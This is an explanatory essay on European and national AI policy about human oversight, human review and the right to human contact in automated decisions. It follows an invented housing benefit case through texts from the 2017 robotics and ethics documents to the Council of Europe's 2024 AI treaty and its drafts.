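# Human review of automated decisions and the right to human contact in European and national AI policy

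## What the two principles say

Public authorities and companies in Europe use software to make decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Two principles recur in the laws and policy documents on this practice. The principle of oversight is that designers should build these systems, and organisations should run them, so that people can watch over them, stop them and revise their decisions. The principle of human contact is that anyone affected by a system's decision in a serious matter should be able to reach a human being.

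An invented case shows what each principle adds. Ana rents a flat and applies to her city for housing benefit. The city's program reads her bank records, estimates her monthly income and compares it with a limit of €1,900. Ana normally earns €1,600. In March her employer also paid her €900 it had owed her since the previous year, which the program counts as regular wages. It puts her income at €2,500 and sends her a letter of refusal the same night, though nobody at the city has looked at her claim.

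If the city follows the principle of oversight, a team leader in the benefits office checks the daily figures, notices that refusals have jumped, opens a few files and finds the same mistake in each. She can overturn those refusals and switch the program off until someone repairs it. Ana may receive her money without learning that anything went wrong. Under the principle of human contact, Ana herself can reach a person, at a counter or on the telephone, who explains the letter and hears about the back payment.

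A review of the refusal falls between the two. In such a review, an officer reads Ana's file, sees that the €900 was a one-off and grants the claim. This requires that staff can revise the system's decisions, and it also puts a person on Ana's case. Much of the disagreement over wording in this field is about whether "reaching a human" includes this kind of review or only a conversation.

### Decision, oversight, review and contact

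An *automated decision* is a decision that a machine makes about a person with little or no human judgment of the case. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection inside the EU's own institutions, includes decisions by programs that follow fixed rules as well as those that use artificial intelligence. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines the term more narrowly in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The UK GDPR is the country's data protection law, and ADM stands for automated decision-making. When a payment terminal rejects a type of card that the shop does not take, the ICO holds that a human made the decision earlier, by choosing which cards to accept. In its view, the machine makes a decision only when it evaluates information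 about the person. Ana's refusal qualifies because the program had to estimate her income. If the program had only compared a figure she typed in with the limit, the city could argue that whoever set the limit made the real decision.

The refusal is also a *solely automated decision*, one in which no human takes a meaningful part. Adding an employee to the process does not necessarily change that, because *meaningful human involvement* requires someone with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The ICO adds that this person must review every case, not just a sample, before the decision takes effect. In the ICO's example of a human decision, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker's repeated lateness, and the personnel manager goes through the record before deciding to issue a warning. By contrast, an officer who confirmed Ana's refusal along with three hundred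 others in one morning would have had little meaningful involvement in it.

*Human oversight* is the ability of people to monitor a running system, understand its output, override it and stop it. Formal authority alone does not give people this ability. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they were hindered by heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override, and that managers in some offices discouraged or forbade it.

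*Human review* means that a person with the power to change a particular decision reconsiders it. The ICO calls this "human intervention" in companion draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), and distinguishes it from human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making the decision. Intervention happens afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. The reviewer should see the data the system used and any new evidence the person supplies, in Ana's case the payslip showing the arrears.

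*Human contact* is access to a person to talk to, whether or not that person can change a decision.

A city can provide any one of these without the others. It might staff an excellent monitoring desk but give applicants no way to question a letter. If the mistake affects only Ana, it will not show up in the daily figures. The city might instead offer review through a web form, where Ana uploads her payslip, an officer she never meets corrects the calculation, and a new letter arrives. She has then had a complete review without speaking to anyone. The ICO lists the chance to put one's own point of view as a separate safeguard, but a written statement can serve for that too. Or the city might run a friendly helpline whose staff can see the refusal on their screens but cannot change it. That helps somebody who does not understand the letter, but not Ana, who understands it and needs the refusal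 corrected so she can pay her rent.

Review can also take place without oversight, but this is wasteful. Officers reverse refusals one at a time for people who complain, while the program keeps making the same mistake about those who do not. This is a good reason to follow the ICO's advice to track how often reviewers change the outcome, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

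### In the loop, on the loop, in command

European documents usually offer three arrangements for the human's role in automated decisions. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the European Commission, the EU's executive, included them in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission explained them in a policy paper published the same day, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

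With a human *in the loop*, a person takes part in every decision. In Ana's city, the program would draft the refusal and an officer would approve it before it was sent. With a human *on the loop*, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in; the Commission's definition also includes the ability to intervene during design. The program would then send the letters every night unless an officer stopped one. With a human *in command*, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. The city council might have this role and could let the program handle renewals but not first applications, or refuse to buy it.

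The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, called for a "human-in-command" approach in 2017, before the guidelines were published. In the press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the EESC's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained that people should have technical control of AI and also decide "if, when and how" it enters daily life. Command in this sense does not guarantee Ana any specific protection, because a council could consider the matter carefully and choose to let the program refuse claims without human supervision.

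The difference between "in" and "on" the loop is harder to see, and the spatial metaphor does not help much. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a causal test instead. The human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it can but they are able to change or block the result. If the officer in Ana's city is off sick, her claim waits if the officer's role is in the loop, but the refusal goes out if it is on the loop. Timing matters too, because an officer who reads the logs every Friday can get the program corrected for next month's applicants but cannot stop a letter that left on Tuesday.

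The expert group presented all three arrangements as ways of achieving oversight, but Baum and Laux disagree about the one in which a person must approve each decision. In their account, a person who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process and may click without thinking, so the city can have a human in the loop and no oversight. An overseer stands outside the process, prepared and equipped to intervene. They accept that one employee may hold both roles, but that employee then has a conflict, because they supervise a process they are part of. This matters in practice because putting a human in every decision sounds like the most protective option. It is also the most expensive, and the Commission remarked that it is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

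An organisation can mix the arrangements according to what is at stake in each outcome. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the machine rank households and assemble a queue for human judgement, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A housing office could adapt that rule by paying clear claims automatically and holding every refusal for an officer, who would be in the loop for refusals and on the loop for grants. The office could not then have sent Ana's letter without a human decision. The officer might still have missed the back payment because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

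### Duties, rights and the force of a document

The principle of oversight usually imposes a duty on those who make and use a system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its output and to disregard or override it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that a human's mere presence does not satisfy the article, because the human must be able to override the output. The Act also requires the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, to assign oversight to competent and trained staff. In Ana's story, the software company would have to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the city would have to provide the staff, but Ana would not have to do anything.

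Review and contact are more often rights that the affected person must invoke. According to the ICO, even thorough spot checks of automated decisions do not count as human intervention, because the person concerned did not initiate them.

The duty and the right each cover a gap in the other. A duty protects people who never complain, including those too ill, busy or intimidated to do so. A right helps the person whose case the monitoring missed, but only if she knows that a program decided her claim and that she may object. The EDPS warns that people do not always know this. The ICO therefore wants organisations to explain the individual decision, and how to challenge it, when they deliver it.

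Whether a duty or right is legally binding depends on the document in which it appears. Laws are binding, and treaties bind the states that ratify them. Ethics guidelines, recommendations and most declarations are not binding, however firmly they are worded. The Commission stated that the 2019 guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations, though it added that many existing laws already reflected parts of them. If Ana's city ignored the guidelines, she could embarrass it by citing them, but she would need a law to win a case. A document's title is not a reliable sign of whether it is binding. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is binding law, while many other charters are statements of intent.

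Two organisations with confusingly similar names and symbols produced most of the European texts. The European Union is a political and economic union of 27 states. Its institutions make law for its members, and it has a court in Luxembourg to ensure that they comply. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is a separate body of 46 states, including all the EU's members. It drafts minimum legal standards that governments can choose whether to sign, and it includes the European Court of Human Rights.

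### Why there is always a threshold

No version of these principles could sensibly apply to every automated decision. The Commission compared a program that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and concluded that the book program could operate with less supervision. The ICO similarly contrasts a video service's recommendations, which normally fall below its threshold, with the refusal of housing support, which is above it. Limits are needed partly because a video service makes recommendations constantly and could not operate if a person had to review each one. Reviewing trivial complaints would also leave officers less time for serious cases such as Ana's.

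Every text needs some test of seriousness. The test may be whether the decision has a legal effect on the person, or an effect of similar weight, or it may be a list, set in advance, of uses that count as high-risk. *Serious situation* is shorthand for whatever threshold a rule sets. A test of effects is based on what happens to the individual, but it leaves room for argument in each case. A list of uses is easier to apply, but it can miss a harmful use that nobody thought to include.

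The risk threshold can also serve different purposes. Muller wanted the degree of risk to determine whether a human or a machine decides, as Agence Europe reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. In high-risk cases a human would decide, perhaps with a machine's help. In other cases the machine could decide, provided that a human could explain the reasons for its decision. The Commission's paper instead uses a sliding scale, on which a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less people can oversee it. Neither approach by itself gives Ana a review or a telephone number, unless the rule also uses the threshold to determine when she has a right to them.

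The refusal of Ana's application would count as a serious effect under almost any test. Suppose the program had instead put her application at the bottom of the queue, so that she waited four months for an answer. The city could call that an administrative matter, but she might still lose the flat. The same treatment can also be trivial for one applicant and ruinous for another, depending on their savings. The ICO says that an organisation that cannot confidently tell which people its decisions seriously affect should apply the safeguards to everyone.

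## The European policy documents that stated the principles, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2023, European bodies set out the two principles in six general documents, none of which would have given Ana an enforceable claim against her city. The drafters borrowed from one another, so a reader can trace how individual phrases became stronger or weaker from one text to the next. Control over machines fared much better in this process than contact with people.

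### Care robots and the right to human contact

The proposal for a right to human contact grew out of a discussion of care robots. In 2015 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, began to examine how robotics and AI affect human rights. It commissioned a background study from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch body that researches the social effects of technology. *Human rights in the robot age* (van Est and Gerritsen, 2017), the resulting study, examined six technologies, including self-driving cars, software that assists judges, and robots that look after older or disabled people.

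They thought these robots could also benefit the people who use them. Users of My Spoon, a feeding robot, said it gave them back their dignity because they could eat independently and in private. Several studies of Paro, a soft robotic seal, suggested that it lifted the mood of nursing home residents and got them talking to one another. Alice, a Dutch robot, asks its users whether they have been in touch with their families lately.

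Van Est and Gerritsen worried that robots might replace human company. People readily attribute feelings to machines, and a vulnerable resident might mistake a talking robot for a grandchild and pay less attention to their real family. They also cited research on solitary confinement, which deprives prisoners of almost all sympathetic contact, and researchers who believe that a robot's company cannot make up for the lack of a human's. The evidence for Paro's benefits came from studies of residents who had used it, while the forecast that care robots would leave people isolated rested on analogy and expert opinion.

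Their legal basis was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life and, with it, the freedom to form relationships with other people. They derived a "right to meaningful human contact" from this article and paired it with a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, which updates the older right to be let alone. The second right was meant to address tracking that people can hardly escape. For example, when Dutch shoppers objected to shops following their phones by Wi-Fi, two members of the government told them to switch the phones off.

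Van Est and Gerritsen called both rights "novel", but on meaningful human contact they recommended only that the Council of Europe clarify how far the existing right to family life should include it, and in which contexts. They thought dehumanising practices might also occur outside care, so their version of the right could in principle have applied in a housing benefit office. Their main recommendation was a new treaty on human rights in the robot age, modelled on the 1997 Oviedo Convention on biomedicine. Governments had concluded that convention six years after the Assembly called for it.

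### How the Assembly reworded it

The Assembly's rapporteur, the French politician Jean-Yves Le Déaut, based his report, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), on the Dutch study. He kept the phrase "meaningful human contact" in the body of the text, but in the heading he changed the right to a choice between human contact and help from a robot. The Assembly followed the heading in Recommendation 2102, published under the same title (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2017). It proposed guidelines on recognising new rights, including a right for elderly and disabled people in care "to choose to have contact with a human being rather than a robot".

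One clear advantage of a choice is that it also respects people who would rather eat with My Spoon than with a helper. In other ways the new wording is narrower. It omits "meaningful", so a carer who comes in for five minutes and barely speaks would seem to satisfy it. It covers only the care of elderly and disabled people, although Le Déaut had also mentioned raising children, and it offers nothing to someone in Ana's position. It also depends on the person being able to choose. A resident who believes the robot is her grandchild may be the least likely person in the home to ask for human company, even if she needs it most.

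The Assembly went much further on control. It wanted guidelines on keeping every machine, robot and "artificial intelligence artefact" under human control, and it said people must be able to withdraw any power they give to an intelligent machine. These proposals were not limited to particular sectors or to serious cases, so they would cover both the city's benefits program and a thermostat with enough software. The Assembly did not propose that a person affected by a decision should be able to have it reviewed.

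The Assembly's legal committee considered whether human rights law already protected human contact. Its rapporteur, Cilevičs (2017), suggested in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* that a complete loss of human contact might raise an issue under Article 3 of the European Convention, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The threshold for Article 3 is very high, so it might help a resident who never saw another person but would be unlikely to help someone who could not get past a recorded menu. The committee had more success on accountability. It persuaded the Assembly to add that humans remain responsible for what AI systems do, even if nobody ordered the harmful act.

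Recommendation 2102 was not binding, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. It also asked for guidelines rather than for the rights themselves. The governments replied that October in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). They agreed with the recommendation's general thrust and "noted" the proposals for guidelines. They referred the question of care to their human rights committee, which was to bear the Assembly's concerns in mind when it returned in 2018 to an earlier recommendation on older people. They gave no specific answer on human control of machines. Human contact came up again some years later in the drafts of the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

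### The European Parliament's resolution on robots

The European Parliament had taken up the subject two months before the Assembly voted. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), its resolution of 16 February, covers subjects from research funding and drones to employment, and treats liability for damage caused by robots as the first issue to legislate on. The resolution also calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times".

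A charter for engineers and designers, attached to the resolution, explains what human control at all times might mean in practice. Under its principle of reversibility, a robot should have a model of which of its actions can be undone and how, so that the user can return to the point before things went wrong. Designers should also build in obvious "kill switches", but only ones "consistent with reasonable design objectives", which weakens the promise of control at all times. The Parliament was stricter about surgical robots and wanted a human surgeon to plan the treatment and make the final decision to carry it out. This would keep a human in the loop, but the resolution contains no equivalent for decisions about benefits or loans.

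The Parliament came closer than the Assembly to calling for human review. In the preamble it stated that automated decision-making, by both companies and public authorities, needs built-in safeguards and "the possibility of human control and verification". It also held that it should always be possible to give the reasons for a decision that can substantially affect someone's life. "Verification" suggests that a person checks a particular result. But the Parliament did not say who may demand the check or whether the person who does it can change the outcome, and Ana would need to know both.

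The Parliament's view of care was close to that of the Dutch study. It wrote that human contact is a fundamental part of care and that replacing people with robots could dehumanise it, although robots could also take over routine tasks and leave staff more time for patients. The Parliament did not make human contact a right, but Van Est and Gerritsen cited the same passage, which they had read in the committee's draft, in support of such a right.

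The Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It asked for a directive on civil law rules for robots. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules* (2017) says the Commission was free to refuse as long as it gave reasons. The charter's code of conduct for engineers was expressly voluntary. The size of the majority is uncertain. EU Reporter gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

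### The ethics group's statement of March 2018

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, gives the fullest argument for human control. The group advises the Commission, but the statement represents the views of its fifteen members, not the Commission's position.

The argument begins with the word "autonomous", which the group puts in quotation marks when it applies the word to machines. Autonomy in the philosophical sense is a person's capacity to set their own rules and goals. A machine that works without an operator lacks this capacity, so the group concludes that it cannot have the moral standing or dignity of a person. Because human dignity is the foundation of human rights, the group argues that "meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible" in anything that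 affects people or their environment. It considers deciding about people as one decides about objects or data unethical, even where it is technically feasible. The step from dignity to intervention is the contestable one, since a machine without dignity might still treat Ana as fairly as an officer would.

The group's "must" requires only that intervention be possible. A city whose program sends refusals every night could claim to comply if one officer were able to stop them. The group also did not specify whose intervention it meant. If it meant the officer's, this is a rule about oversight, but if it meant Ana's, it is close to a right to review. The scope is very broad, because the group applied the rule to all "matters that concern human beings". That phrase sets no threshold, so it covers film recommendations as well as refusals of housing benefit.

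In a second passage, under the heading of autonomy, the group wrote that all such systems must "honour the human ability to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions". This is close to the EESC's human-in-command approach from the year before, and it protects Ana no better, because the city chose to delegate.

The group also said that systems must be transparent and predictable, because users could not otherwise intervene in them or terminate them when they thought this morally required. It thus treated transparency as a means of making it possible to stop a system. This is sensible, since a benefits office that cannot follow what its program is doing may not know when to switch it off. But the "users" here are again the people who operate the system. The group also recognised that a human presence can be a sham. It asked whether people would become "moral crumple zones", put into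 a system only to take the blame when it fails, and it adopted the demand for "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons.

Contact appears only near the end, in the passage on data protection and privacy, where the group wrote that "consideration may be given to the ongoing debate" about introducing a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". These are the Rathenau pair, with profiling and nudging added. The group did not say that either right should exist, only that the debate may be considered, and it did not say by whom. On control, the group wrote "must" and presented the requirement as a consequence of human dignity. It used the original, broad form of the contact right, without the Assembly's restriction to care, but its endorsement was weaker than the Assembly's.

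The group could have made a stronger case from its own premises. Its section on dignity described human dignity as partly a matter of social relations, and concluded that people need to know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human. It also called for legal limits on machines that pass for people. But it did not say that someone who finds out she is talking to a machine may ask for a person. If Ana rang the city and a synthetic voice answered, the group's principles would entitle her to know that it was synthetic, but not to speak to a person instead.

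### The 2019 guidelines

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its ethics guidelines. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes the group as independent. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the guidelines build particularly on work by the European Group on Ethics and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. A first draft had drawn more than 500 comments.

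The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is human agency and oversight. This requirement begins by saying that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making", as reprinted on the page *Human agency and oversight* by PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project. The guidelines assign oversight to those who run a system, through the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command arrangements, and agency to the people who use the system or are affected by its results. Under agency, they cite the right in EU data protection law not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Their discussion of fairness adds that people should be able to contest decisions and seek redress, which is closer to review than anything in the ethics group's statement.

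The High-Level Expert Group on AI was also more definite than its predecessors about human contact. Under transparency, the fourth requirement, it wrote that AI systems should not present themselves as human, and that people should have the option of human interaction instead where this is needed to comply with fundamental rights. This option is not limited to care, and "should" is firmer than "consideration may be given". However, the organisation that runs the system will normally be the first to judge whether fundamental rights require a human, and it also has to pay for the staff. Since the guidelines were voluntary, Ana's city could have decided that no human was required, or not considered the question at all.

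Oversight may be prominent in these texts for a practical reason. Koulu, in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, argues that human oversight attracts lawmakers because it is an easy safeguard to introduce and observe. An authority can name a supervisor and show an inspector the job description. Koulu warns that oversight may then become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anybody's rights. A right to contact would be harder to satisfy through paperwork alone, because callers notice when nobody answers.

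### The 2023 declaration

The European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade has the highest political rank of the six documents. The presidents of the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the Commission signed it in December 2022, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal the following month. In it, the three institutions committed to algorithmic systems that allow human supervision of all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights. For workers, they went further and promised to ensure human oversight of important decisions. They also promised to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI.

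The declaration's wording sets a usable threshold, unlike the ethics group's "matters that concern human beings". It also refers to the supervision of *outcomes*, which could include a single refusal as well as the system that produced it. But it gives the affected person no procedure for requesting a review of that outcome and no right to reach a human being. It promises everyone online access to key public services, while its preamble leaves existing policies on offline access unchanged. Despite its title, the declaration creates no new rights enforceable in court, since its signatories described it as declaratory and without effect on existing legal rules.

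### Control, review and contact compared

| Document | Control of systems | Review of a decision | Contact with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Est and Gerritsen, 2017 | Relevant well beyond weapons | Existing data protection right, hard to use | New right, scope for the Council of Europe to clarify |
| European Parliament, 2017 | "At all times", with reversibility and kill switches | "Verification" must be possible; no procedure | Fundamental to care; no right |
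| Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2017 | Every machine, with power people can withdraw | Missing | A choice, for elderly and disabled people in care |
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018 | People decide whether, when and how to delegate | Intervention "must be possible"; no procedure | A debate that one may consider |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2019 | First of seven requirements | People should be able to contest decisions | An option where fundamental rights require it |
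| Declaration on Digital Rights, 2023 | Supervision of outcomes that affect safety and rights | Missing | Missing |

All six documents deal with control, but those that mention review say little about how it would work, probably because the drafters thought data protection law already covered it. Le Déaut pointed to Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, nicknamed the "Kafka provision", which restricted certain fully automated decisions. People affected by such a decision could ask for human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. He doubted that this was enough, because people often cannot tell that a program has shown them a higher price or left them out of an advertisement's audience, and so do not know to complain.

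Le Déaut also pointed to the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, which governments were then revising. The Committee of Ministers attached comments from the treaty's expert committee to its reply to the Assembly, and the experts cited the revision as part of the answer to the Assembly's concerns. The draft gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Under that wording, the city would have had to consider Ana's payslip before refusing her, but the clause did not require a person to read it.

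## The Council of Europe's AI treaty: human review and contact in the drafts and the final text

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its drafts of 2022 and early 2023 contained a right to human review and an option of human contact. Negotiators had removed both by the time they settled the text in March 2024.

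*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces the treaty to 2019, when the Committee of Ministers asked for a study of whether AI needed its own legal framework. A new body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), carried out the study. Its feasibility study of December 2020 already included a right to challenge a decision by an AI system and to demand that a person review it.

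### The proposals of March 2021

In March 2021 a CAHAI subgroup on dignity and autonomy spent two weeks collecting draft clauses for a possible treaty. The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021) reproduces these clauses and records the members' objections in more than 200 footnotes. The document is unusually frank, and the later negotiators published nothing comparable.

Belgium proposed a general right to human contact, and an expert from the Council of Europe's data protection committee edited the proposal. It would have given everyone the opportunity of "contact with a human being rather than an AI system" for any task the system performed, unless the nature of the service or "competing legitimate overriding grounds" ruled it out. The clause did not require the matter to be serious and was not limited to public authorities, so it would have applied to a question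 about a lost parcel as well as to Ana's refusal. An alternative clause followed the Assembly's Recommendation 2102 and offered the choice only to elderly and disabled people in care.

Estonia's representative did not see how anyone had a right to human contact as such, asked "What would this be based on?" and warned that such a right might be neither feasible nor desirable. Estonia called the narrow clause "far better" because states could apply it in practice. The data protection expert wanted to delete that clause, saying it repeated the general one. Luxembourg's member doubted that it made sense to single out two groups when others, such as children, might need a human just as much.

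Estonia's question was fair, and the paper contains no good answer. Van Est and Gerritsen had derived the right from the protection of private and family life, but nobody in the subgroup used that argument. The source that the paper links specifically to human contact is Recommendation 2102, and members had pointed out at their meeting that recommendations cannot create legal rights.

Canada, which took part as a non-member, objected that the general clause had "too many qualifiers" and asked who would judge whether a ground for refusing contact was legitimate. It was also concerned more broadly about new rights that would apply only to AI. It wanted the group, before creating any, to check whether existing rights already covered the matter, and then whether states could achieve the same result through ordinary measures.

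Human review met less resistance. The subgroup's text gave everyone the right to contest a decision that an AI system had made or informed and to demand that a person review it. The proposers wanted to fill a gap in Convention 108, which protects people only when a system processes their personal data. Estonia thought that a right to review "makes better sense" than a right to avoid AI systems altogether, and objected to the label "right to opt out", which the feasibility study had used for review. If Ana could opt out, her city would have to maintain a second, manual procedure. With a right to review, the city could run every claim through the program and have an officer re-examine the results that applicants dispute.

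The subgroup's proposals on human oversight applied to developers and deployers. Estonia considered the first version "far too vague" to implement. Russia, then still a member state, proposed a shorter version that could apply only where the risk to human rights was high.

### CAHAI's final paper

CAHAI adopted its recommendations in December 2021, which the governments received as the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The committee recommended both rights despite Estonia's doubts.

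Paragraph 34 calls for "a mandatory right to human review" of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. Public authorities would have a separate duty to build adequate human review into their processes. The right has an exception for "competing legitimate overriding grounds", the phrase Canada had criticised in the clause on contact.

Paragraph 40 includes human contact in a list of safeguards for any AI system that helps decide matters affecting people's legal rights or other significant interests. People should be able to ask for a human "in addition to or instead of an AI system". National law could make exceptions where necessary and proportionate. Paragraph 61 repeats the idea for a possible additional instrument on the public sector.

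The committee therefore gave human contact a wider scope than human review. If a bank's program refused Ana a loan, she could insist on speaking to an employee, but paragraph 34 would not entitle her to have that employee reconsider the refusal. If the city's program refused her housing benefit, she would have both rights. Paragraph 31 recommends a provision to ensure "the necessary level of human oversight" of the systems themselves.

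### The drafts of 2022 and 2023

A successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the treaty. Its chair proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in June 2022. Article 7(2) provided for a right to human review wherever an AI system "substantially informs or takes decision(s)" affecting a person's human rights, legal rights or interests. The draft applied to private as well as public bodies, so Ana could have used this right against the bank too.

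The chair weakened the provision on human contact at the same time. CAHAI had recommended a right to choose a human, but Article 7(4) required states to provide that option only "where appropriate". National law would govern the exercise of both safeguards, and Article 8 allowed restrictions for reasons that included "the economic well-being of the country". A government might have tried to use that ground to avoid the cost of staffing telephone lines. The general principle of oversight in Article 5(6) also no longer contained the word "human" and required "adequate oversight mechanisms" where appropriate.

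The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January, moved the two safeguards to Article 20. The right to review in Article 20(1) covered decisions affecting "human rights and fundamental freedoms" and dropped the earlier reference to legal rights and interests. This could have mattered to Ana, because a city's lawyer might argue that housing benefit is a legal entitlement but not a human right. Article 20(2) kept the option of human contact in almost the same words, and a new third paragraph required effective access to the safeguards for people with disabilities. Article 21 replaced the long list of permitted restrictions with a single requirement that restrictions be necessary and proportionate "in the pursuit of a legitimate public interest".

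In July 2023, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the right to human review. Article 14(1) instead required "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in line with existing domestic and international law. Article 14(2) still obliged states to offer, where appropriate, the option of interacting with a human "in addition to, or instead of" the system. Under this draft, Ana might have spoken to a city employee, but she would have had no express right to have anyone reconsider her claim.

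An asterisk marked Article 14 as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The July draft suggests that the chair, after hearing the states go through the previous draft, thought agreement was more likely without human review. It does not prove that the states had agreed to drop it.

By December, both safeguards had changed again. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published after the second reading mentioned human review again, but only in the opening words of Article 15(1), "Recognising the importance of human review". The word "oversight" followed in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not settled. These opening words gave a reason for providing safeguards but did not require states to provide human review. The draft dropped the option of human contact, and Article 15(2) now dealt only with telling people that they were interacting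 with an AI system.

Stoyanova concludes from the published drafts that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection. She dates the main changes to July 2023, when the chair's new text stopped regulating companies directly and dropped the term "AI subject". Earlier drafts had used that term for a person affected by an AI system and had given such people several specific rights. Article 14(2) of the July draft still contained the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, although Stoyanova lists it among the rights removed that month. That right did not become a duty to notify people until December. Stoyanova's broader finding holds for human review, which never returned as a right.

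### What the 2024 text requires

The committee finished its work in March 2024 and deleted even the opening words about human review. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, describes two late attempts to restore human review to the text. On 13 March, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard of the right to human review. In April, the Parliamentary Assembly unanimously urged the Committee of Ministers to mention human review in Article 15(1). The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without the change.

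Article 8 requires states to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, adapted to the context and the risks. It does not specify that humans must carry out the oversight. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) lists possible forms of oversight that include audits, regulators, technical standards, ethical guidelines and education programmes. It also encourages states, without obliging them, to adopt measures that provide for effective oversight, "including human oversight".

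Under Article 15(1), states must ensure that "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" are available when an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. Each state judges for itself whether an effect is significant. Under Article 15(2), people should be told, where the context calls for it, that they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. The explanatory report gives chatbots on government websites as a likely case. If Ana put her question to a city chatbot, the city would probably have to tell her that it was an AI system, but the treaty would not oblige the city to connect her to a member of staff.

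The explanatory report is much more specific about human review than the treaty. It explains that when an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, the guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", which covers human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the people responsible should have the competence, training and authority for the task, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. An officer who could see Ana's refusal but not change it would lack the authority described here.

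But the same report begins by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. It also explains that the treaty creates no new human rights and that states may fulfil many of their duties by keeping existing laws. If Ana's country already lets benefit applicants appeal to an officer, it must keep that appeal effective when the city starts using AI, but the text does not plainly require a country without such an appeal to introduce one.

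The treaty might also not cover Ana's case, because its definition of an AI system excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people. It would cover a program that estimates income with a statistical model, but probably not one that adds up every payment labelled "wages", even though that program could make the same mistake about her €900.

### Whether human oversight is still compulsory

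Amoroso's answer based on the text alone is a "plain and resounding 'no'". He then considers the explanatory report, starting with how much weight it should have. Under the rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document that the parties have accepted in connection with a treaty can form part of its context, which interpreters must take into account. Government experts helped to write the explanatory report, and no state appears to have objected to it, so it might seem to qualify as context.

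Amoroso rejects this reading because of the report's opening disclaimer. He contrasts the report with the one on the revised Convention 108, which the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed as part of that treaty's context. He therefore treats the AI report as supplementary material, which interpreters may use to clarify an unclear provision. Article 15 is unclear, and human oversight is the only example of a guarantee in the report's commentary on it. But the report uses "should", so Amoroso concludes that human oversight is the preferred way to comply with Article 15 but not a compulsory one.

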